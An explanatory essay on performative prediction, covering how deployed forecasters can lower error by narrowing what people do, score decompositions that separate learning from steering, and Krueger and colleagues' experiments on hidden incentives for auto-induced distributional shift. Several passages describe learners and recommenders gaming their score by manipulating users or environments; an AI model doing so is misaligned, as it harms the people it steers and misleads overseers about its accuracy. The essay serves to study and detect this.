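# Detecting when a deployed prediction system makes its environment more uniform

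## How a forecast can change what it forecasts

A prediction is performative if publishing it or acting on it influences the outcome. Performative predictions are common. Banks forecast who will repay a loan and set interest rates accordingly, navigation services forecast journey times and drivers choose routes based on them, and video platforms forecast clicks and arrange their pages to match. These organisations then score their forecasts against outcomes that the forecasts helped to bring about. A better score may mean that the forecasting has improved or that the outcomes have become easier to forecast.

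Suppose a video service predicts whether a user's next click will be on a cooking video or a football video. The user clicks on each kind half the time, and the service is right half the time. The service could improve by learning that 90 per cent of the user's evening clicks go to cooking and 90 per cent of the equally numerous morning clicks go to football. Its predictions would then be right 90 per cent of the time, and the user would watch the same videos as before. The service could also fill the page with cooking videos until 90 per cent of all the user's clicks go to cooking. It would then be right 90 per cent of the time by always predicting cooking. The accuracy figure is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether the service has learned the user's tastes or narrowed them.

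### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

A self-fulfilling forecast makes the outcome it predicts more likely. Merton (1948) named the phenomenon in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* and illustrated it with a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors queue to withdraw their money, and the bank fails within two days. Merton contrasted this with predictions about Halley's comet, which cannot alter its orbit. He also noted that a false prophet can cite the course of events as proof of having been right all along, which makes it hard to judge forecasters by results.

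A self-defeating forecast makes the outcome it predicts less likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes drivers leaving a concert when an accident has partly blocked the main road. A navigation service predicts that a small cross-country road will be fastest, so many drivers take it and it jams. Such effects lower a forecaster's measured accuracy, whereas self-fulfilling effects raise it.

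### Whether a public forecast can come true

Economists worried about this long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), he reasoned that any forecast published with authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome it predicted. *Fortune Tellers* (Friedman, 2014), a history of the first American forecasters, quotes his comparison with Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, each trying to guess what the other will guess in an endless chain of reactions.

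Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, writing separately about election forecasts the same year, granted that a public forecast alters events and asked whether some forecast might still come true. Suppose the forecast is a single number p between 0 and 1, and R(p) is the outcome, on the same scale, once p is public. The forecast comes true if R(p) = p. The gap R(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0, because no outcome lies below 0, and it cannot be positive at p = 1, because no outcome lies above 1. If R is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, the gap must be zero for some p from 0 to 1. That value is called a fixed point, and a forecast published there comes true.

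An election forecast can be accurate even after voters respond to it, whether they favour the expected winner or the underdog. Suppose voters favour the expected winner, so that a candidate forecast to get a share p of the vote gets 0.3 + 0.5p. A forecast of 50 per cent produces 55 per cent, but a forecast of 60 per cent produces 60 per cent. If voters instead favour the underdog, and the share is 0.9 − 0.5p, a forecast of 50 per cent produces 65 per cent, but a forecast of 60 per cent again comes true.

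The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but not that anyone can find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster would have to know the whole function R, including how far the public will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in markets under uncertainty a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Real responses also jump. For example, school counsellors often give extra attention to students whose predicted chance of success falls below a fixed line, so a tiny change in the forecast can greatly change what happens to the student.

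*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) removes much of this difficulty by letting the forecaster choose at random between forecasts. Consider an event whose chance is always one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50 per cent or less, and one point below it when the forecast is higher. No single forecast comes true. But if the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 50 per cent and a slightly higher figure, the average outcome matches the average forecast. Perdomo proved that forecasters can find such randomised forecasts efficiently from data, however the event responds to the forecast. So Morgenstern was too pessimistic about whether public forecasts can be right. Whether a forecast that comes true also has the best score is a separate question that requires more exact terms.

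### The distribution map, stability and optimality

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed source. The developer picks the model with the smallest average loss on those data, where the loss is a penalty for each wrong or inexact forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) replaces the fixed source with a distribution map, a function that gives, for each model, the data that would result from deploying it. In the paper's running example, a bank charges a high interest rate to applicants its model rates as risky, and the high rate makes them more likely to default. A severe model and a lenient model would therefore leave the bank with different repayment records, even if the same people applied.

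In symbols, θ stands for a model's settings, D(θ) for the data that follow from deploying it, and ℓ(z; θ) for the loss on a single case z. The performative risk of the model is its average loss on its own data:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ).

The model appears twice in this formula, once in the loss and once in the data. In the basic framework the map has no memory, so deploying the same model always produces the same data. This is a simplification, especially where tastes or habits build up over months. Later researchers have extended the framework to cover such cases.

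A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all the candidates. A performatively stable model has the lowest average loss of all the candidates on the data that follows from its own deployment, so retraining it on fresh data returns the same model. A model can meet either condition without meeting the other.

This is why a stable model looks optimal to the people who run it. They can fit the best model they can to the data collected after deployment and find that it does no better than the one already in place. But they have tested every alternative on data that the deployed model helped to produce. Deploying an alternative would have led to different data, which nobody has collected. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that data from a single deployment is enough to certify stability, while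 certifying optimality requires knowing how every candidate would perform on the data that would follow its own deployment.

Stable and optimal models can differ even in very simple settings. Perdomo and colleagues give an example that amounts to two groups of people and an event that may happen to each person. The chance of the event is ½ + μ + εθ in the first group and ½ − μ − εθ in the second. Here μ is the lean the groups would have without the forecast, θ is the lean the model forecasts, and ε measures how strongly the forecast shifts the outcome in the same direction. A stable model must forecast the lean that results, so θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε). The optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), a larger lean.

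When μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable model forecasts 75 per cent for the first group, and the event happens to 75 per cent of them. The optimal model forecasts 83.3 per cent, but the event happens to only 76.7 per cent, so its forecasts are wrong by almost seven percentage points. Yet it has the lower average squared error, 0.1833 against 0.1875 for the stable model. This is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, counting the event as 1 and its absence as 0. The optimal model's error is lower because its exaggerated forecasts move the outcomes further from an even chance.

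In the jumping example above, the randomised forecasts near 50 per cent are correct on average but have a squared error of about 0.25, the highest possible in that setting. A constant forecast of 0 has a squared error of only 0.01, because the event then happens one time in a hundred. Perdomo concludes that a forecaster judged on accuracy alone does better by steering, which means changing the data instead of just fitting them.

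### Variance and entropy

In both examples the error fell because the outcomes became less spread out. Variance, the usual measure of spread for numbers, is the average squared distance from the mean. For an event that happens with chance p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5 and zero when the event is certain or impossible.

Outcome variance is the total spread of the outcomes being forecast. Residual variance is the spread that remains after accounting for everything the forecaster knows. It equals the average variance within groups whose members the forecaster cannot tell apart. Outcome variance minus residual variance is the spread between the groups' averages, which is the part of the total that the forecaster can predict.

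In the video service example, let a cooking click count as 1 and a football click as 0. When the service learns that the user's habits differ between morning and evening, outcome variance stays at 0.25 and residual variance falls to 0.09. When the service narrows the user's habits, both fall to 0.09. A forecaster who gives the correct probabilities has an average squared error equal to the residual variance, so the two cases can be distinguished by outcome variance but not by this score.

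It does not always do so. In the example with two groups, provided that the groups are of equal size, outcome variance is 0.25 whichever model is in use, because the groups lean in opposite directions by the same amount. The effect of the forecasts shows up only inside the groups:

| Forecast for the first group | Chance that results | Residual variance | Squared gap between forecast and chance | Average squared error |
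|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 0.2100 | 0.0400 | 0.2500 |
| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| 83.3% (optimal) | 76.7% | 0.1789 | 0.0044 | 0.1833 |

The error in the last column is the sum of the two columns before it. Moving from the stable model to the optimal one makes the forecasts less truthful, which raises the error, but it also makes the people within each group more alike, which lowers the error by more.

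Variance can be calculated only for numbers, but many outcomes, such as the genre of a film, are categories. Their spread can be measured with entropy. If the categories have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in units called bits. This is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to find out which category came up. A viewer who divides their time equally among four genres has an entropy of 2 bits. If one genre takes 70 per cent and the other three take 10 per cent each, the entropy is about 1.36 bits, and a viewer who watches a single genre has an entropy of zero. Entropy does not depend on how far apart the outcomes are. Journeys that are equally likely to take 10 or 60 minutes have the same entropy as journeys that are equally likely to take 34 or 36, but a far greater variance.

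### Who is present and how each person behaves

Spread can fall because people change or because some of them leave. A music service might have 100 equally active listeners, of whom 80 play only pop and 20 play only opera. If the opera listeners cancel, the variance of what the service's listeners play drops from 0.16 to zero, even though nobody's taste has changed.

Covariates are recorded characteristics that help with forecasting. In covariate shift, the mix of these characteristics changes but their link to outcomes does not. In concept shift, the link itself changes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a hospital example of each. A system that sorts patients by urgency may change which patients arrive. This is covariate shift, because the same symptoms still point to the same conditions. A model that flags patients likely to be readmitted may prompt follow-up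 care that keeps them at home. This is concept shift, because patients with the same characteristics now have different outcomes.

How a shift is classified depends on what the service has on record. If it has no record of its listeners' tastes, the departure of the opera lovers will look like concept shift, because listeners with the same recorded characteristics now play different music. Following the same individuals over time shows whether their listening changed or the mix of listeners did. Either kind of shift can be performative drift, which the deployed model causes, or intrinsic drift, which would have happened without it. For example, a hospital's patients may grow older because the town's population does. The usual software alarms for changing data do not distinguish performative drift from intrinsic drift.

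### Four separate questions

Anyone who claims that a forecasting system has made its environment more uniform in a way that raised its score and harmed people has to show that the spread of outcomes fell, that the system caused the fall, that the fall raised the system's score, and that someone is worse off.

A forecast can make outcomes more uniform and help people even as its own error rises. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) discusses American school districts that forecast which students will graduate so that they can help those at risk. Suppose a model gives a group of students a 40 per cent chance of graduating, which would be correct if nobody stepped in. Counsellors respond to the forecasts by helping the students, and 95 per cent graduate. The forecasts have thus reduced the variance of the outcomes from 0.24 to about 0.05. The students are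 better off, but the squared error of the forecasts rises from 0.24 to 0.35 because far more students graduate than the model predicted.

In a case that Fybish and Susnjak raise, a forecast of death leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. Suppose the model gives a group of patients a 90 per cent chance of dying, when 60 per cent would die with full treatment. Treatment stops, and 90 per cent die. The forecasts have again reduced the variance, here from 0.24 to 0.09. This time the squared error also falls, from 0.33 to 0.09, so the model's record improves even though three in every ten patients died who would have lived with full treatment.

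## How a score can improve without better forecasting

In the hospital example, the squared error of the forecasts fell from 0.33 to 0.09 although the model stayed the same. To see where the improvement came from, take a group of people whom the forecaster cannot tell apart. They all receive the same forecast f, and their outcomes y have the average m. Each person's error is then

y − f = (y − m) + (m − f).

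Squaring the right-hand side gives (y − m)² + 2(y − m)(m − f) + (m − f)². Averaged over the group, the middle term vanishes, because m − f is the same for everyone and the distances y − m average to zero. What remains is the variance within the group plus the squared gap between the forecast and the group's true average. Averaging over all the groups gives

mean squared error = residual variance + average squared gap.

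If Y is the outcome, X is everything the forecaster knows, and f(X) is the forecast, this can be written as E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]. The group average E[Y | X] is called the conditional mean.

In the hospital, withdrawing treatment raised the death rate from 60 per cent to the forecast 90 per cent. This cut the residual variance from 0.24 to 0.09 and the squared gap between the forecast and the death rate from 0.09 to zero. So 0.15 of the improvement came from more uniform outcomes, and the other 0.09 came from the death rate rising to match a wrong forecast.

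### What belongs to the forecaster

When a forecast cannot affect the outcome, the residual variance is the same for everyone who works from the same information, so only the gap measures the forecaster's skill. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) call this variance irreducible error in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, because a forecaster can lower it only by changing the task, for instance by collecting other data.

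Hundreds of researchers competed to predict American children's school grades at age 15 from 12,942 pieces of information gathered by age nine. The best model's squared error was only 19 per cent lower than that from predicting the average grade for everybody. Interviews with 40 of the families suggested why. During the term in question, one boy, Charles, attended an online school from the family's basement, where he often played video games. His grade average was 1.75, against a prediction of 3.15. Nobody could have learned this from data collected six years earlier. His mother then banned him from the basement and his grades recovered. A programme that imposed similar restrictions on all such pupils would probably make grades more predictable, even if forecasting methods did not improve.

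A system that influences people can also close the gap without correcting its forecasts. Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, work out the expected squared error when a platform first predicts what people will do and then pushes them towards the prediction. It is the sum of

- the variance of behaviour around its new average,
- the square of (average push + bias), where the bias is the true average without the push minus the model's average forecast, and
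- the variance of the forecasts from one training sample to another.

A push equal and opposite to the bias removes the middle term. In the hospital, the bias was 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 and the push was +0.3. Any push in that direction reduces the term if it is less than twice the size of the bias. The push does not change the last term, so a model trained on too few cases keeps that part of its error.

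Shmueli and Tafti illustrate the formula with a fictitious ride-sharing platform that wants to sell risk scores to an insurer. The platform predicts how much each driver in a trial group will use its app while driving, then adjusts its notifications until the drivers behave as predicted. The insurer sees accurate scores, and the drivers the platform rated as dangerous have become dangerous. The example shows what is possible, but Shmueli and Tafti offer no evidence that any company has done this. They also doubt that anyone could use the manipulated error to calculate what the error would have been without the manipulation, because that requires the original bias and noise, which are hard or impossible to estimate.

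### Uniformity and error

Outcome variance is the sum of the residual variance and the variance of the group averages (the law of total variance). Only the residual variance enters the squared error. If the forecaster already knew about the differences between people that disappear, outcome variance falls but the squared error stays the same.

Suppose a video service has equal numbers of cooking fans and football fans, who are equally active. Cooking fans click on cooking videos 90 per cent of the time and football fans 10 per cent of the time. The table shows how a correct forecaster's squared error changes when these habits change, both when the service can tell the two kinds of fan apart and when it can't.

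| Clicks on cooking (cooking fans, football fans) | Outcome variance | Error if the service can tell them apart | Error if it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 10% (at the start) | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 90%, 90% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 50%, 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 99%, 1% | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

In the second row, the football fans have adopted the cooking fans' habits, so the two groups are identical, but a service that knows its users gains nothing from this homogenisation. In the third row, the groups have also become identical, by both moving toward the middle, and the same service's error has nearly tripled. Its error falls only in the last row, where the groups have moved further apart and each has become more regular in its habits. A service trying to lower its error would therefore have a reason to make each user more regular, but no general reason to make users resemble each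 other.

With a yes-or-no outcome, a group's average determines its variance, so a change in one usually comes with a change in the other. For quantities such as viewing hours, the average can change while the variance within the group stays the same. Suppose one group watches two hours a week on average and an equally large group watches ten, with a variance of 4 within each. The variance across everyone is 20. If both groups' averages move to six hours and the variance within each stays at 4, the variance across everyone falls to 4. A forecaster who knows each person's group and predicts that group's current average has a mean squared error of 4 both before and after the change.

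The last column of the table shows when uniformity and error are linked. A service that cannot distinguish the fans forecasts 50 per cent for everyone at the start, so its residual variance includes the difference between the groups. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) uses the same chances, 90 and 10 per cent, to show that such a forecast can be perfectly calibrated, meaning that events given a 50 per cent chance happen half the time. Because the forecast lumps together people who differ, it still has an extra squared error of 0.16, called the grouping term in the paper. Recalibration, which adjusts forecasts to match observed frequencies, cannot remove this term, but homogenisation does in the second row of the table.

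A service treats different people as the same when it has no record of the difference, when its model ignores the record, or when the record is too coarse. Lundberg and colleagues describe a girl whose record was too coarse. Asked at age nine how close she felt to her mother, she chose "not very close", the lowest of four answers. Her home life was probably far worse than that of most children who gave the same answer, and her grade average was 1.25, compared with a prediction of 2.71. If the lives of all the children who gave that answer became more alike, predictions for them would improve with no change to the model. A service with crude records therefore has more to gain from similarity between people than one with a detailed history of each user.

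### The Brier score and the base rate

For yes-or-no events, forecasters usually call the mean squared error the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. Allan Murphy divided it into three parts in 1973:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) derives the reliability, uncertainty and resolution terms in two steps. It first groups cases that received the same forecast and splits the error into the variance within groups and a squared gap, as above. The average squared gap is the reliability term, which is a penalty despite its name and is zero when events happen exactly as often as forecast. The paper then uses the law of total variance to write the variance within groups as the variance of outcomes (uncertainty) minus the variance of the groups' event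 rates (resolution). Resolution is large when cases with high forecasts turn out very differently from cases with low ones.

The uncertainty term is also the score of always forecasting the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended the split to strictly proper scoring rules in general. These are formulas under which only an honest forecast has the best expected score, provided that the forecast does not affect the outcome.

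Weather forecasters and engineers who test image classifiers can treat uncertainty as given, because their predictions do not change the outcomes. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) compares ways of recalibrating image classifiers on a standard set of pictures. One method cut miscalibration from 0.063 to 0.009 (all figures are multiplied by 100), but it also cut resolution from 8.282 to 7.177, and the Brier score more than doubled, from 0.781 to 1.832. Uncertainty was 9 in both cases, so the whole difference in score came from the forecasts.

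A deployed system can change the uncertainty term. Suppose a video service forecasts a 72.4 per cent chance of a cooking click for half its users and 27.6 per cent for the other half. It then fills its pages with cooking videos, and its forecasts rise to 100 per cent for half the users and 80 per cent for the others. The forecast probabilities are correct in both periods.

| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Skill |
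|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

The Brier score has improved, falling by more than half, but the skill score in the last column has dropped from 0.20 to 0.11. The skill score is 1 − (Brier score ÷ uncertainty), the share of the base-rate forecaster's error that the service avoids. Forecasting 90 per cent for every user, with no knowledge of individuals, would now give a Brier score of 0.09, and the service does only slightly better. A calibration check would not detect this, because reliability is perfect both times.

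*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) shows that comparing Brier scores across populations can mislead. In simulations based on American health data, a model that overstated nearly everyone's risk of osteoporosis by ten percentage points had a median Brier score of 0.064. A perfect model of who smokes scored worse, at 0.168. About 7 per cent of the people had osteoporosis and 26 per cent smoked, so osteoporosis was easier to predict. Hoessly advises against comparing Brier scores across different data, or at least urges great care. If a service changes its users' habits, the users before and after the change are, for this purpose, two different populations.

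A skill score can fall without the forecaster getting worse. Hoessly points out that when people's true chances are all similar, even perfect forecasts score close to the base-rate forecaster. In the example above, the service's forecasts may be the best anyone could make.

The conclusion can also depend on the scoring rule. Engineers who predict clicks often use log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. They divide it by the log loss of a constant forecast of the average click rate and call the result normalised entropy. Lower is better, and 1 means no improvement on the constant forecast. *Memento* (2026), a paper on Meta's advertising models, reports normalised entropy, and *Kunlun* (2026), on large recommendation systems, recommends it because it allows comparison between data with different click rates.

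In the video example, normalised entropy improves from 0.85 to 0.77 while the Brier skill score gets worse, because log loss gives more credit than the Brier score does for the half of users whose clicks have become certain. If the later forecasts were 93.3 per cent for nine-tenths of the users and 60 per cent for the rest, all the Brier figures would be the same, but normalised entropy would worsen to 0.89. Reporting the uncertainty and resolution terms themselves is safer than relying on a single ratio.

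### Learning and steering

The Brier split shows that the outcomes have become easier to predict. It cannot show that the model made them so. For that, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a new model θ with a reference model φ, usually the one it replaces. Write Risk(θ, D(φ)) for the average loss of the new model on the data that follow from deploying the old one. The performative risk of the new model, its loss on its own data, is then

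PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The equation is true by definition, since it adds and subtracts the same quantity. It is useful because its two terms correspond to different ways of getting a low error. A developer lowers the first term by learning, which means fitting the data as they are. The second term, in brackets, is the change in the model's error when its deployment changes the data. If this term is negative, steering the data has lowered the error.

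Suppose the old model had an error of 0.20 on its own data. The new model has an error of 0.19 on the same data, and 0.12 on the data collected after its deployment. The total improvement is 0.08. Learning accounts for 0.20 − 0.19 = 0.01, and steering for 0.19 − 0.12 = 0.07. A dashboard that shows only 0.20 and 0.12 would make the whole improvement look like better forecasting.

The 0.19 has to come from data the new model has not influenced. Engineers can calculate it before launch from stored records, but they cannot yet know the 0.12. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) explain in *Performative Power* that a firm that trains on historical data minimises only the first term, and that it needs randomised experiments or an explicit model of how people respond to optimise the sum. They also prove that the extra gain from optimising the sum is small if the firm has little performative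 power, meaning little ability to change what people do.

Stored records go out of date. If the football season ended soon after the launch, clicks might have become easier to predict under any model. The new model might then have an error of 0.15 on people who still use the old one, and steering would account for only 0.03. To measure that error, the service has to keep some people on the old model as a holdout group.

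The split also depends on the choice of φ. Suppose the old model had already narrowed what people watched, and the new model would have an error of 0.24 on data from before there were any recommendations. Measured against that data, steering lowered the error by 0.12 instead of 0.07. If a service used the deployed model as its own reference, D(φ) and D(θ) would be the same data, and the steering term would be zero however much the model had changed people's habits. This is roughly what happens when a service retrains until its model is stable and then compares each month with the last.

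Even with both models fixed, the share of the improvement attributed to the data depends on the order of the comparison. The calculation above changed the model first and the data second. One could instead change the data first and score the old model on the new data. If its error there is 0.16, the change in the data accounts for 0.04 of the improvement and the change of model for the other 0.04. The results differ because the new data suit the new model better than the old one, and the two orders assign that advantage differently. Anyone who reports a figure for steering should therefore name the reference model and the order.

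A steering term of 0.07 could come from people changing their behaviour, from people leaving, or both. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) divides a change in average loss into a part due to the mix of people and a part due to their outcomes. Suppose the old data has equal numbers of regular and erratic users, and the new model's error on it is 0.10 for regular users and 0.28 for erratic ones, an average of 0.19. If many erratic users leave and regular users become three-quarters of the total, the average drops to 0.145 even if nobody behaves differently. The change in mix then accounts for 0.045 of the 0.07, and changed behaviour accounts for the remaining 0.025.

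This method works only if the same kinds of people appear in both periods. If every opera listener has cancelled, nobody can observe how the new model would have affected them. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) therefore compares outcomes only among the kinds of people in both datasets, and counts the effect of the others separately.

An improvement from steering does not necessarily extend to people the system has not influenced. In the example, if such people resemble the old users, the new model's error among them would be closer to 0.19 than to 0.12. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a routing company that tests its forecasts on selected drivers in San Francisco before releasing them to the whole Bay Area. In the worst case, the test drivers behave in ways that fulfil the forecasts and the wider population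 does the opposite, so the model performs better in the trial than it will after release.

They also applied their theory to German employment records, for a system that assigns people to job training if it predicts long-term unemployment. The more people the system assigned to training, the weaker their guarantee about the accuracy of its forecasts for the whole population.

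## Why a learning system may come to reduce variance

Developers who train a system to minimise squared error usually want better forecasts, but the same target also rewards the system for making outcomes less spread out. Whether the system learns to do this depends on the training procedure, and changing that procedure can lead the system to steer outcomes even if the target stays the same.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated this in small experiments. They coined the phrase auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a system's input data caused by the system's own outputs. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and so prevents the crashes it predicts. It is a concern when a system scores better by changing the people it was supposed to predict.

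### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the system's score. The incentive is revealed to the learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden. The learner pursues the incentive if it shows the behaviour.

Suppose a news site's recommender predicts which article each visitor will click. If some kinds of visitor are easier to predict than others, there is an incentive to drive the rest away. A training algorithm that uses only the error on the current visitor hides this incentive, because it doesn't account for how today's recommendations affect who visits tomorrow. The developers might reveal the incentive by running several versions of the recommender for a month and keeping the most accurate. Even then, the recommender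 may not drive visitors away, for instance because it is too hard to learn which articles put people off.

Developers routinely hide incentives from models. For example, they keep test answers out of the training data so that a model can't get a perfect score by memorising them. Krueger and colleagues warn that this protection is fragile, because developers who don't know that an incentive is present, or which part of the training procedure hides it, can reveal it by accident. Even if the incentive to change people's tastes stays hidden, a recommender may still change them as a side effect.

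Good behaviour is weak evidence that an incentive is hidden, because a system may lack the capacity or training to behave otherwise. The three researchers therefore built "unit tests", problems so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

### Paying now for an easier task later

In the supervised test, the learner forecasts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, at every step and has no other information. Both average zero. The variance of y₂ is always 1. The variance of y₁ is normally σ², but it drops to zero if the learner forecast more than 0.5 for y₂ at the previous step. Forecasts are scored by squared error, so the honest forecast is zero for both numbers. A learner fails the test to the extent that it forecasts more than 0.5 for y₂.

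Such a forecast is wrong, and it has a price. Forecasting 0.5 adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the expected squared error on y₂, which rises from 1 to 1.25, and a forecast just above 0.5 costs almost exactly the same. The benefit arrives one step later, when y₁ has become perfectly predictable. If σ² is 1, the expected errors are as follows:

| | Error on y₁ | Error on y₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecasts | 1 | 1 | 2 |
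| First step with a forecast just above 0.5 for y₂ | 1 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| Each later step with the same forecast | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Steering raises the learner's error by 0.25 at the first step and lowers it by 0.75 at every later one. If future errors count as much as present ones, steering reduces total error in the long run whenever σ² is above 0.25. If each step's error counts γ times as much as the previous step's, where γ lies between 0 and 1, steering reduces the weighted total when γσ² is above 0.25. A learner that ignores future errors has a γ of zero, so it never benefits from steering.

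Ordinary training ignores the future in this way. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, adjusts each forecast slightly in the direction that would have lowered the error on the data just seen. This moves the forecast for y₂ towards the number that came up, and so towards zero on average. When the variance of y₁ disappears at the next step, the method adjusts to the easier data without linking them to the earlier forecast for y₂. In the experiments, learners trained this way almost never revealed the incentive.

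The results changed when the researchers added population-based training. Engineers use this method to tune settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. It trains many learners side by side and ranks them at regular intervals. After each ranking, it replaces the forecasts and settings of the worst 20 per cent with those of the best 20 per cent, and makes small random changes to every learner's settings. In this experiment, the researchers ranked learners by their error on the last step of the interval.

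Suppose a few learners' forecasts for y₂ have risen above 0.5 by chance. At the next step y₁ has no variance for them, so their expected error is about 1.25, while the other learners' is 2. If the method ranks the learners at that step, these few will tend to finish near the top, and the method will copy their forecasts into the worst learners. The method can spread these forecasts just by comparing results, without modelling how a high forecast for y₂ makes y₁ easier to predict.

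Learners trained with this method often failed the test when the population was large and the intervals were short. A large population is more likely to contain a few learners that have strayed far enough to benefit. Short intervals allow more copying before gradient descent pulls the forecasts back to zero.

### Short-sighted learners that look ahead

The other unit test uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards. The agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per round, and one that always defects gets −0.5. The researchers set γ, the weight on future rewards, to zero, so the agent should maximise only the current round's reward and defect.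 Cooperation corresponds to steering, because the agent gives up some reward to make its next task easier.

Population-based training again produced failures, even when it ranked the agents after every round. A longer time horizon cannot explain that result. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the method also picks up a correlation between rounds. An agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it tends to be receiving the extra point when it is ranked. To separate the two explanations, they replaced the copying procedure with one that adjusted agents to maximise their total reward over an interval. Those agents cooperated only when the interval was longer than one round.

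Experiments tested the correlation using Q-learning, a common method that keeps an average of the rewards that have followed each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. The agent chose one move in ten at random. If its previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5, so the agent would defect. But its moves come in streaks. The first defection after a streak of cooperation earns +0.5 and each further one earns −0.5, so the average for defecting soon drops and the agent goes back to cooperating. In the failed trials, both averages stayed close to −0.07, and the agent cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

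This happened in three of five runs, and in 10 of 30 when the researchers ran more. It also required a contrived start, in which they gave the agent an invented memory of a bad experience with defecting and began the game as if it had just cooperated. Without this start, the agents always learned to defect. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect steering from Q-learning in general, but it shows that setting γ to zero does not always prevent it.

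### A simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues then built a crude model of a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one article at the top of the page, and the user clicks on an article. Users of that type then become more likely to visit, by an amount that depends on how much they like the top article. Their interest in the top article's topic also grows, whichever article was clicked. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks.

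The experiment ran 20 recommenders at a time, each with its own audience, and was repeated 20 times with population-based training and 20 times without it. Every ten steps, this training copied recommenders, favouring the more accurate ones. The copying made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, each audience had usually shrunk to a single type of user.

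Accurate recommenders might change their audience more for other reasons, so the researchers also compared the two methods at equal levels of accuracy. Population-based training caused less change than ordinary training below 60 per cent accuracy, but more above it. The researchers infer that only fairly strong performers can exploit the revealed incentive. Another possibility is that some recommenders passed 60 per cent because their audience had narrowed, since accuracy was measured on audiences that the recommenders had already changed.

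The simulation cannot show whether real recommenders make their users more predictable, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell has claimed, because its designers wrote the effects of recommendations into the model. They tested whether a change of training method strengthens those effects. It did, as long as the types of user were about equally common at the start and the mix of users changed faster than their interests. Ordinary training changed the audience too, so narrowing does not depend on a revealed incentive.

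### Context swapping

One proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates several learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner makes its copy easier, another learner benefits, because the first has moved to a different copy by the next step. Population-based training ranks learners against each other, so making the environment easier now lowers a learner's own relative standing.

In both unit tests, context swapping reduced failures almost to the level seen in ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten agents ranked after every round, where cooperation was still as high as 20 per cent. Context swapping also prevented every failure of the Q-learning agents.

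In the news simulation, the remedy made no noticeable difference to the shift under population-based training, and it slowed learning under ordinary training. The copies of the environment stay much alike in the unit tests, but the audiences of a news site drift apart, so a recommender that suits one may not suit the next. The method also assumes that the copies do not affect each other, but users of a real platform talk to one another and share links.

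### Training that produces score-seeking

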